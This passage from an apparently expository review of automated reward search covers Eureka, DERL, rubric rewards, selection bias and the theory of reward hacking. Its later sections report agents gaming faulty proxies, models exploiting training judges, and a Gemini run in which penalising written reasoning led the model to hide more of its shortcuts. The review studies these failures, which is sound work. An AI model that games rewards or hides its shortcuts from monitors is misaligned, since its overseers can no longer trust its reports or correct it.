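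The effort also differs. Eureka's searches used up to 400 training runs per task, and nobody reports how many runs went into the human rewards. Some of those rewards have faults that an expert with more time would probably have found. In a task where two hands bring a kettle to a bucket, the human reward includes a bonus of $0.5 - 2d$, where $d$ is the distance between the kettle's spout and the bucket. The agent receives it only when both hands are close to their objects. If the spout and the bucket are 0.4 metres apart, the bonus is −0.3, so the agent loses reward when it gets its hands into position. When Ma and colleagues gave Eureka this reward to improve, the first revision changed the bonus to $1 - 2d$ and multiplied it by five, which makes it 1 at the same distance. Success rose from 11% to 91%, but the revision changed other terms too, so the fault may not explain the whole gain.

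As in the comparison with sparse rewards, the PPO settings favour the human-written rewards, so the generated rewards might have done better with settings tuned for them.

The language model may also have seen benchmark code during its training. Ma and colleagues considered this unlikely for GPT-4, because both benchmarks came out around or after September 2021, when its training data ended. They also found that Eureka's rewards generally correlated only weakly with the human ones. On the drawer task, one of its best rewards had a correlation of −0.30 with the human reward, so it was not a reworded copy. Leakage is more plausible in the later comparisons, because newer models have more recent training data, which may include the benchmarks and even Eureka's published code.

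To check for leakage, Gao and colleagues invented two tasks for the Ant robot: lying on its back with its feet in the air, and running to a checkpoint and back. RF-Agent's rewards led to success rates of 73% and 82%, compared with 64% and 52% for Eureka and 12% and 5% for the sparse reward. The models can therefore write useful rewards for tasks they have probably never seen. These tasks had no human-written reward to compare with, so the experiment doesn't establish how much leakage helped in the comparisons with experts.

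Together, these studies are good evidence that a search with about 80 training runs and a reliable metric can usually match or beat a benchmark's original reward on that metric. They do not test whether such a search would beat an expert with the same metric, number of runs and list of secondary aims.

### Changing the reward and the observations together

Reward design is only one part of setting up a task. Park and colleagues tested whether Eureka could also write the code that determines what the agent observes and how its outputs control the motors. They used the Anymal task and a score between 0 and 1 that rises as the robot follows its commands more closely.

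| What Eureka designed | Eureka | Human design |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.986 | 0.973 |
| Observations | 0.967 | 0.973 |
| Actions | 0.982 | 0.973 |
| Reward and observations | 0.196 | 0.973 |
| Reward and actions | 0.536 | 0.973 |
| All three | No working code | 0.973 |

Eureka roughly matched the human design when it changed one part of the environment and people had designed the rest, but performance collapsed when it had to design the reward and the observations together. Another of Park and colleagues' experiments suggests that improving one part at a time can also fail. They switched each part between a plain version and the human design, always making the single change that helped most. In all three environments, this search could get stuck at a combination that no single change would improve. A better combination could differ in as many as four parts.

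Dierkes and colleagues, by contrast, found that searching for reward weights and learning settings together worked well. Their search adjusted numbers in code that already ran, so even a poor combination usually produced a score the search could learn from. Eureka had to write two programs that worked together, with the same 80 candidates it had for writing one. The failure comes from one task and a 2024 version of GPT-4, so a newer model or more candidates might give better results. Until someone shows this, Eureka's success on benchmarks is weak evidence that it can set up a new task alone, because people had already chosen the observations, actions and starting positions in those benchmarks.

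### Training costs and real robots

Training agents accounts for almost all the cost of program search. Ma and colleagues used a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, on which one five-round search took less than a day. Gao and colleagues used four consumer-grade RTX 3090 cards. Their searches took an average of nine hours for 80 programs on an IsaacGym task and 40 hours for 512 programs on a two-handed task. On the Ant task, language model fees were about 32 cents for RF-Agent and 18 cents for Eureka. Letting the model read more of the search history, as RF-Agent does, makes sense if it saves even a few training runs.

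These searches are practical because IsaacGym runs thousands of copies of a robot in parallel and can train an agent in minutes. Park and colleagues point out that some of the best methods for training real robots in simulation take weeks per policy. If each policy took two weeks, five rounds of 16 programs would take ten weeks, even with enough machines to train a whole round at once. Preliminary tests that take little compute, like EvoNav's, would be most valuable for these slower methods, but EvoNav has been tested only on crowd navigation.

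There is much less evidence from physical robots than from simulation. DrEureka, a 2024 successor to Eureka, uses a language model to write the reward and set the ranges for domain randomisation, which varies simulator properties such as friction and mass during training so that the policy still works when the real values differ. According to an OODA Loop news report, DrEureka needs only a high-level description of the task, and its policies transferred to the real world better than those trained with human-designed rewards. If so, rewards written by a language model can be useful outside simulation. But because the language model also sets the randomisation ranges, a better result on a robot does not by itself show that the reward was better.

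## Reward search in the training of language models

The agent can also be a language model. Its starting state is the question, its actions are the tokens it writes (words or parts of words), and its trajectory is the finished response. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, so the task objective can serve as the training reward, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. This is called an outcome reward. A pretrained model often gets some answers right before reinforcement learning begins, so it may avoid the long wait for a first success that stops a robot hand from learning.

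An outcome reward still says little about the steps. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, note that it cannot reliably separate a correct answer reached by sound reasoning from one reached by shallow pattern matching. The arithmetic of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common training algorithm for language models, shows why. The model writes a group of responses to the same question, and GRPO turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

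$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes the tokens of a response more likely if the response's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a correct response gets the same 1.73, including the tokens of any mistake that did not affect the answer. If all eight responses are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

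### Format rewards and rubrics

Engineers often add a format reward for correct layout, such as putting the answer between tags where the checker can find it. In the baseline that Ahmadi and colleagues used, correct tags earn 5 points, a correct answer earns 3, and a clearly wrong answer loses 1.5. With correct tags, a clearly wrong answer therefore scores 3.5 in total and a correct answer scores 8.

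Many questions, such as requests for medical advice, have no single answer to check. For these, engineers can use a rubric, a list of criteria that a second language model, the judge, applies to each response. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as a weighted share of the criteria met:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. If a rubric has one essential criterion, one important criterion and one pitfall, a response that fails only the important criterion gets 1.9/2.6, or 0.73. An outcome reward is the special case with one criterion.

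A language model used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, a model trained on the generated rubrics scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for one trained on a judge's unaided rating. Much of that gain came from the reference answers. A model trained with a judge that compared responses with the reference, without a rubric, scored 31.7%, and one trained on rubrics written without the reference scored 32.0%.

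### A proposer that learns from its trials

*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, DERL, in which a second learner decides how to combine reward terms. This learner, called the proposer, is a small language model with 0.5 billion parameters. It writes an arithmetic expression that combines four simple scores into a training reward.

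The researchers set aside 20% of the training tasks for validation. In each round of the outer loop, the proposer writes eight expressions, and each one trains a separate inner model on the other 80%. The inner model's success rate on the validation tasks is the score $v$ of its expression $\phi$. GRPO converts the eight scores into advantages $A_1, \ldots, A_8$, as it does for responses. Apart from some limits on how far the proposer can change at once, it then adjusts the proposer's parameters $\psi$ in the direction

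$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} A_i\, \nabla_\psi \log P_\psi(\phi_i)$$

where $P_\psi(\phi_i)$ is the probability that the proposer writes expression $\phi_i$. Expressions that beat the others in their round become more likely. The formula needs no derivative of $v$, so the inner loop can be hours of training, whereas the gradient method of Zheng and colleagues had to differentiate through the policy update. The proposer reads the same instruction every round and retains past results only through changes to its parameters. A frozen language model like the one in Eureka has to get them through its prompt.

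One test was ALFWorld, a household simulation in text, with tasks such as putting a watch in a safe. The first score, $g_1$, is 1 if the attempt succeeds. For the others, the inner model labels each action, for example as exploration or planning, and a simple rule scores whether the action fits its label. The averages of these step scores over the first, middle and last third of the attempt are $g_2$, $g_3$ and $g_4$. The proposer found this reward, among others:

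$$R = g_1 + g_2 \cdot \frac{g_3}{2} - \frac{g_4}{3}$$

For example, a successful attempt of six steps with step scores of 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0 has the four values (1, 0.5, 1, 0), and its reward is $1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 - 0 = 1.25$.

Because of the product, a good start counts only if the middle goes well too. The last term oddly penalises well-labelled actions near the end. If the last two steps had also scored 1, the reward would drop to 0.92. But a success always earns more than a failure, since every success earns at least 0.67 and every failure at most 0.5. A plain average of the four scores doesn't guarantee this, because it gives 0.75 to a failure whose steps all score 1 and 0.25 to a success whose steps all score 0.

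The minus sign before $g_4$ probably means little. In one run, the proposer wrote this expression twice, and the two inner models scored 0.859 and 0.898 on validation. An expression that adds $g_4$ instead scored 0.875, 0.893 and 0.879. The validation score is too noisy to rank the rewards that work, but it clearly separates them from rewards that fail. Over the first four rounds, the average score rose from 0.44 to 0.87, mainly because the proposer stopped writing expressions that failed to run or penalised success.

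Another expression reached 0.865 even though it gave $g_2$ a weight of only 0.0001 and the later scores even smaller weights. This is almost a plain outcome reward, but the step scores still affect training because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group. When all eight attempts fail, their rewards differ only through the step scores, and the division scales these tiny differences up to full size. The small terms therefore break ties among attempts with the same outcome. Shrinking a dubious term may not make it harmless, because it can still drive learning on the hardest and easiest questions.

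### Why the same ingredients help in one domain and hurt in another

Cheng and colleagues compared DERL with the outcome reward and with a plain average of the four scores. ScienceWorld is a text simulation of school science experiments, GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH contains harder problems. The "unfamiliar" columns show results on kinds of task that were not included in the search or the final training. The mathematics results are for models trained on MATH alone. All figures are percentages of tasks solved.

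| Reward | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, unfamiliar | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 76.6 | 29.7 | 21.1 | 10.9 | 82.9 | 59.1 |
| Average of the four scores | 88.1 | 30.5 | 37.9 | 18.0 | 83.6 | 54.9 |
| DERL-base | 91.0 | 65.0 | 47.7 | 30.1 | 83.2 | 60.5 |
| DERL-full | 91.8 | 76.4 | 98.2 | 31.3 | 84.1 | 60.9 |

A household task takes many actions but gives only one signal at the end, so step scores add information about which parts of the attempt went well. Averaging these scores into the reward raised success on familiar ALFWorld tasks by 11.5 points. It added only 0.8 points on unfamiliar tasks, perhaps because a model can earn much of the averaged reward by labelling its actions neatly. DERL-base more than doubled the success rate on unfamiliar tasks, a gain of about 35 points. The best human design, a reward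 for reasoning steps called RLVMR, reached 56.3% on these tasks, about 9 points below DERL-base.

In mathematics, the outcome reward ($g_1$) is already reliable, and the extra scores mostly measure presentation. They check whether the answer is in a box ($g_2$), whether the response has markers such as "Step 1" ($g_3$), and whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the text ($g_4$). The plain average of the four scores gives 0.75 both to a correct boxed answer without step markers and to a wrong boxed answer that has the markers and mentions the correct number along the way. A reward that DERL found, $g_1 + 0.5g_2 + 0.1(g_3 + g_4)$, gives the correct answer 1.6 and the wrong one 0.7.

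When the models trained on both mathematics sets, format and averaged rewards raised GSM8K scores by up to 3.9 points but lowered MATH scores by about 3. This may be because models lose more marks through poor presentation on easy problems and through faulty reasoning on hard ones. DERL improved on the outcome reward by less than 2 points on MATH, so its main benefit there was avoiding the drop in scores seen with the format and averaged rewards.

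### Two variants and their costs

DERL-base starts every inner model from the same original model and produces one reward. DERL-full splits the length of a single training run into rounds. All eight candidates in a round start from the best inner model of the previous round, as in population-based training, so the search produces a sequence of rewards, one for each round.

With either variant, the researchers then discard the inner models, train a new model on all the training tasks with the chosen reward or sequence, and test it on held-out tasks not used in the search. The reported score therefore does not come from the winning run, which may have been lucky, and a mediocre reward cannot look good just because its run started from an already skilled model.

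On ALFWorld, DERL-base trained eight inner models in each of 16 rounds, with 40 epochs per model. An epoch is nominally one pass through the training data. The search therefore took up to 5,120 epochs, compared with 100 for the final training run. DERL-full trained eight models in each of ten rounds, with ten epochs per model, for a total of 800 epochs, and did better on the unfamiliar tasks. But each of its ten rewards suits one stage of one training schedule, which makes them harder to reuse.

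The score on familiar ScienceWorld tasks jumps from 47.7% to 98.2%, even though the two variants score almost the same on unfamiliar ones. The changing reward may work as a curriculum, as it seems to have done in Capture the Flag. Training a model on the same schedule with randomly chosen rewards would test whether the particular rewards matter.

### Trained, frozen and random proposers

A search that trains dozens of models might find a good reward by chance. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran three searches on GSM8K, each with a budget of 56 inner models, using a smaller inner model than in the main experiment. One was a random search that drew expressions from the untrained proposer. Another used a frozen proposer, GPT-4o, which received the previous round's expressions and scores before writing new ones.

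| Method | Final test accuracy | Average of inner models, first round | Average of inner models, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 75.8 | – | – |
| Random search | 76.5 | 76.1 | 74.8 |
| Frozen GPT-4o | 77.2 | 76.9 | 77.0 |
| DERL-base | 79.2 | 75.1 | 78.3 |

Only the trained proposer improved over the rounds. This trend is stronger evidence than the 2-point lead in the final column, because each round's figure averages eight models. A search with half the budget, four expressions per round, also ended at 79.2%. When the researchers reversed the sign of the format score, the proposer learned to give it a negative weight, and the final model still reached 77.8%.

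However, the frozen model received only total scores from one round, without the component values that Eureka supplies or the longer history that later systems keep. The experiment therefore shows that a small trained proposer can beat GPT-4o used this way, not that it would beat a current model with richer feedback. The comparison with the outcome reward is also unmatched, because that baseline had no search. Dierkes and colleagues found on robot tasks that tuning the learning settings often helped as much as tuning the reward, so a fair comparison would use the 56 runs to tune the baseline's learning settings.

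### A search that ranks rewards on the test set

Ahmadi and colleagues also searched for a GSM8K reward, but had a language model, Kimi K2, write the rewards as Python code. It wrote ten in each of five rounds, and the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each one together with the fixed format and answer rewards. Accuracy rose from 43.8% with the fixed rewards alone to 66.0% with the best combination, which added five of the discovered rewards to them.

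The candidate rewards were ranked on the same 1,319 test questions used for the final result. With that many questions, chance alone gives each measured accuracy a standard error of about 1.3 points, so picking the best of 50 equally good rewards would inflate the winner's accuracy by roughly 3 points. This bias is too small to explain a 22-point gain, but it makes the exact figure unreliable. Retraining the winner twice with new random seeds doesn't correct the bias, because the test questions stayed the same.

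The best single reward only counts the lines of reasoning and gives the maximum score for three or more. A model could exploit it by breaking its text into short lines. The trained model wrote about six lines on average, and more in correct responses than in wrong ones, which is some evidence against padding. The fixed rewards still checked the answer, so the line count did not have to measure correctness.

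The researchers credit the ranked feedback for the improvement. Their evidence is that five rewards drawn at random from the pool gave an F1 score (a combined measure of correct and readable answers) of 0.047, compared with 0.795 for the best combination. But they made only one random draw, and it included a reward that scored 0.059 alone. The average candidate improved only from 0.596 in the first round to 0.632 in the last. As with DERL, avoiding very bad rewards seems to matter more than ranking the good ones.

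### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed rubric may not be informative throughout training. *EvoRubrics* (2026) points out that it may be so strict early on that every response scores low. Later, every response may meet it. In both cases the responses get similar scores, so GRPO has little to compare.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) updates the rubric at every training step. The model being trained searches the web and writes long reports with citations. GPT-4.1 reads eight reports on the same question and writes new criteria that separate the better ones from the worse. It can also add criteria that penalise unwanted behaviour. In a small experiment, the model began to answer a request for a literature survey with Python code, and new criteria penalised this. GPT-4.1-mini scores the reports, and the program keeps up to five of the new criteria per question, those on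 which the scores vary most.

This differs from DERL's reward search because no outside objective selects the criteria. A criterion with a large spread in scores distinguishes between reports, but not necessarily between good and bad ones. The same judge guides the selection and supplies the training reward, so the two are not independent.

The final tests are more independent because they use rubrics that people wrote or checked, and a Gemini model judges two of the four benchmarks. Reinforcement learning raised scores on those two by 16.0 and 6.4 points, so the improvement is not confined to the judge used in training. On ResearchQA, where GPT-4.1-mini was again the judge, the gain was 7.2 points. Without the changing criteria, the average fell by at most 2 points, so most of the improvement does not come from them. Shao and colleagues found that the runs with the highest training reward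 were not always the best on the benchmarks, and they suspect that some models had adapted to the training judge's preferences.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, train the rubric writer as well. The writer earns a reward when its rubric helps a small frozen judge prefer the better of two responses. One way they decide which is better is to assume that the model's recent responses beat its earlier ones. The same judge then uses the rubrics to train the model. If the model learned to exploit the judge, its newer responses would still be assumed better, and the rubric writer could earn a reward for favouring the exploit. On 12 benchmarks, many with checkable answers, the trained model nevertheless averaged 69.3%, compared with 66.7% for one trained on rubrics written by GPT-4.1. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) has a firmer basis for its rewards.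 It rewards criteria whose satisfaction correlates with a correct final answer, but this limits the method to questions with checkable answers.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much the judge used in training can overstate a model's progress. They trained models on fixed rubrics and had a panel of three stronger judges from different companies apply the same rubrics. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge on medical questions, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the training judge had newly credited at the start, and 65% by the end. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Gunjal and colleagues had used GPT-4o-mini both to train their models and to score them on HealthBench, so some of their gains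 there may also be overstated. They also report a relative improvement of up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test, which does not depend on a judge's preferences.

Even an accurate judge can only apply the rubric it is given. With the rubric in view, the panel preferred the model trained under the stronger judge to the original on 85.8% of medical questions. Without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's responses were more complete but longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded correctness or leaving things out.

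## When the objective that guides the search is wrong

Every reward search ranks candidates by a stated objective, and like the medical rubrics, that objective may differ from what people want.

Three kinds of error can keep a search from producing good behaviour. An omission is something people care about that the objective leaves out, such as damage to a robot's joints when the objective is distance. A mismatched reward has a different optimum from the objective, like the bonus that led a bicycle-riding agent to ride in circles. A measurement error makes a policy's recorded score differ from its average score over all the conditions that matter, usually because the test runs were too few or too similar.

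A search is good at discarding mismatched rewards, provided the fault appears during testing. The circling cyclist never reaches the goal, so an outer loop that counts arrivals would discard its reward. A search would also discard experts' invalid rewards for the Hungry-Thirsty world if it tested them in the layouts where they fail. But if training stops before the cyclist discovers circling, the search may select its reward, and the problem will emerge only when someone reuses that reward for a longer run.

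Selection makes measurement errors worse, because the candidate with the highest recorded score tends to be lucky as well as good. A search also cannot detect that its objective omits something the designer cares about, and it may make the consequences of that omission worse. Suppose a hand-written reward includes an energy penalty, and a robot trained with it covers 90 metres with its joints at 40% of their maximum load. Another candidate reward drops the penalty, and its robot covers 95 metres with its joints at 80%. If the objective is distance, the search picks the second reward and discards the penalty, which was the only record of the designer's concern for the joints.

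### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose a search tests 100 candidates. Each has a true quality $X$ and a measurement error $Z$, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The search has access only to $X + Z$, which has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. On average, the highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is $2.51 \times 1.41 \approx 3.55$.

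Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the true quality behind such a score. With both means at zero, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = x] = x \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

Here the fraction is one half, so the winner's expected true quality is about 1.77, and the other half of its score is luck. Without measurement error, the winner's expected quality would have been 2.51. Dividing the same 100 runs differently helps only a little at best. Testing 50 candidates twice each gives an expected true quality of about 1.84, and testing 25 candidates four times each gives 1.76.

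A held-out test scores the winning candidate again with new random seeds or in conditions not used in the search. The new error is independent of the old one and averages zero, so the expected score is 1.77, and the drop from 3.55 is the part of the original score expected to be luck. This works only if nobody uses the held-out test to choose. If a researcher retests the top 20 candidates and reports the best result, that is a second selection, and luck can inflate its score too.

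A held-out test also misses any error it shares with the first test. Suppose half the variance of $Z$ comes from a simulator in which floors are too easy to walk on, and the other half from chance. The winner's 3.55 then consists, on average, of 1.77 for quality, 0.89 for the simulator's error and 0.89 for luck. A second test in the same simulator gives 2.66. A researcher who assumes that the drop accounts for the whole error still overestimates the policy by 0.89. If the entire error were shared, the second test would give 3.55 again and appear to replicate the result perfectly. An omission from the formula has this effect because both tests use the same formula.

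Switching simulators may replace one error with another. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a simulator or learned model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the real environment. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies.

In the example with 100 candidates, a higher recorded score always implies a higher expected quality. Searching harder therefore raises expected quality by less than it raises the score, but does not lower it. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw true scores fall while measured scores rose, so noise like that in the example cannot fully explain their result.

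### When a proxy cannot be hacked

A proxy is a score that stands in for what people want, which theorists call the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call a true reward and a proxy hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')$$

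In that case, an agent that switches from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ improves on the proxy and gets worse at the real task.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with no randomness. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is then unhackable. Any increase in the proxy gains the owner at least 1 from those two rooms, and neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1, so the owner can't end up worse off. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner.

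A proxy can also safely ignore small differences in value. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives a reward of 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives 2 for the attic and bedroom together and 1 for the kitchen, while the owner values the kitchen more, at 3 compared with 2.5.

Even the safe cases fail once robots can act randomly. Suppose one robot cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom gives them scores of 0.5 and 0, but they are worth 0.5 and 1 to the owner, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

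Skalse and colleagues prove that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, where rewards depend only on the current step, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the possible policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. The proof assumes that the possible policies include at least one policy together with all small adjustments to its action probabilities.

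The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of its visit counts, with the rewards as weights. The visit counts record how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of visit counts along which return increases. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in the visit counts raises the return under one and lowers it under the other, and an agent that can adjust its action probabilities freely can make that change. The same is true among policies with nearly the best proxy score, because they also leave room for small adjustments.

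The result for finite sets of policies is more encouraging. For any true reward, some unhackable proxy ranks the policies differently without giving them all the same score. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the missing condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line, because on a line two rewards can only agree completely or be exact opposites.

An outer loop that compares 1,000 finished policies chooses from a finite set, so a safe objective exists in principle. But the theorem does not provide a way to recognise one without knowing the true reward. The designer also has to write the objective before knowing which policies training will produce.

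A hackable proxy may still be usable, because the definition requires only one pair of policies that the proxy ranks wrongly, even if no training run would produce them. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, although a policy that did so would count as wrongly ranked.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition of reward hacking. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that a base policy produces, and optimising it counts as hacking only if the resulting policy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a proxy and proves that the corrected version rules out hacking in this sense. This guarantee is useful to someone who already has an acceptable policy and wants a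 better one, but it doesn't ensure that the new policy will be an improvement.

### Goodhart's law as geometry

Goodhart's law is the saying that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies a version in which optimising a proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it.

Their explanation also uses visit counts. The visit counts of all possible policies fill a shape with flat walls, which exist because no action can have a probability below zero. Each reward is an arrow through this shape. While training moves through the interior, it can follow the proxy's arrow exactly, and the true reward rises as long as the angle between the two arrows is less than 90 degrees. When training reaches a wall, it must follow it, and moving in this new direction may lower the true reward.

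A two-dimensional example shows the reversal. Let the proxy's arrow point straight up and the true reward's arrow point 60 degrees to the right of it, both with length 1. Training moves up by 1 unit, which raises the proxy by 1 and the true reward by 0.5. It then meets a wall that slopes up to the left, rising 0.6 for every 0.8 across. One unit along the wall raises the proxy by another 0.6, but it changes the true reward by

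$$-0.8 \times 0.87 + 0.6 \times 0.5 \approx -0.39$$

The proxy has now reached 1.6, while the true reward has fallen from 0.5 to 0.11.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping in time. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy $R_1$ and the true reward is at most $\theta$. If $\eta_i$ stands for the visit counts of policy $\pi_i$, training should stop as soon as

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\, \lVert R_1 \rVert$$

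The left side is the gain in the proxy per unit of change in behaviour. The length of $R_1$ on the right leaves out any part of the reward that no policy can affect. In the example, the gain along the wall is 0.6 and $\sin(60°)$ is 0.87, so training stops at the wall. If the designer knew that the angle was at most 30 degrees, the threshold would be 0.5 and training would safely continue, because no true reward within 30 degrees of the proxy falls along this wall.

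To see how common such reversals are, the researchers generated small environments, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states, and drew pairs of rewards at random. They mixed each pair in different proportions to make proxies at various distances from the true reward. The true reward dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure is not an estimate of how often real designers encounter the problem, because people's mistakes are not random mixtures of rewards.

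The stopping rule prevented every drop, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It has to stop as soon as any true reward within the angle would fall, even though most would still be rising. If the true angle is larger than the designer's bound, the guarantee no longer holds. The rule also needs visit counts, which take a lot of computation to estimate for a humanoid. For a large search, it is mainly useful as a rule of thumb that a big change in behaviour is suspicious when it brings only a small gain in the score.

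### Sharp drops as agents become more capable

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, deliberately built nine faulty proxy rewards and trained agents of different abilities on them. They used four environments: motorway traffic with some self-driving cars, restrictions during a COVID outbreak, insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. The proxies had three kinds of fault. Misweighting gives the right aims the wrong importance, an ontological error uses the wrong measure for an aim, and a scope error measures only part of the area or period that matters.

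The table shows what happened as the researchers made the neural networks larger, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell | Sharp drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of journey time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
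| Traffic | Speed measured only near the junction | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too small a penalty for illness | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too small a penalty for jerky movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

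The traffic results show how a sharp drop can happen. A self-driving car is trying to join a motorway, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, but larger networks learned to stop the car on the slip road. Suppose 20 cars slow from 25 to 20 metres per second to let one car in at the same speed. The average is then 20, but if the joining car stops and the others stay at 25, the average is $20 \times 25 / 21 \approx 23.8$. The passengers in the stopped car never arrive, so the average journey time rises sharply.

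Other increases in an agent's capability could have the same effect. In Riverraid, larger networks did not lower the true reward under the misweighted proxy, but longer training raised it at first and then lowered it. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. An objective that works with small, briefly trained agents may therefore fail when an engineer runs the same search with more compute.

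Some of the five cases are clearer examples of reward hacking than others, because Pan and colleagues also chose the true rewards. In the COVID task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. They scored worse because the true reward also penalized the political damage from acting before people could see an outbreak. A health official might prefer their policy. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive overall at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. Whether this is a failure depends on the patient's priorities and insurance. The stopped car is a clearer example, since hardly anyone would want that result.

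A bad proxy can agree with the true reward on sample trajectories. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two early and late in training and found it positive in most cases, including some in which the true reward fell. Methods such as EvoNav that screen rewards on recorded trajectories could therefore accept a bad proxy, since the recordings may contain no example of the behaviour it wrongly rewards, such as a car stopping on the slip road.

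Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller network that a person had approved. Each detector they report scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%. A policy may also act differently from the approved network because it is better.

Developers can train against hacking, so more capable systems do not always hack more. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, made their agents more capable but left the faulty rewards in place.

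### A penalty on what a model writes

Training against hacking can itself go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a language model training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

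Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detail. Features of the solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common during the run. If these features track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, since $1.26 \times 36.4 / 11.2 \approx 4.1$. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

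The model's written reasoning was a useful measure of cheating until it became a target of training. A reward search that ranked candidates by how rarely a model mentioned shortcuts would have scored this run as a success. Google cites this case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Two arguments for search

Supporters of reward search can accept all this and still argue that it is safer than the alternatives, partly because people are better at judging outcomes than at writing rewards for single steps. The experts who wrote invalid rewards for the Hungry-Thirsty world knew what the agent was supposed to do, and the designers of the driving rewards would almost certainly have chosen staying parked over a crash if asked directly. Scoring the whole trajectory avoids such mistakes because the designer doesn't have to predict how rewards add up.

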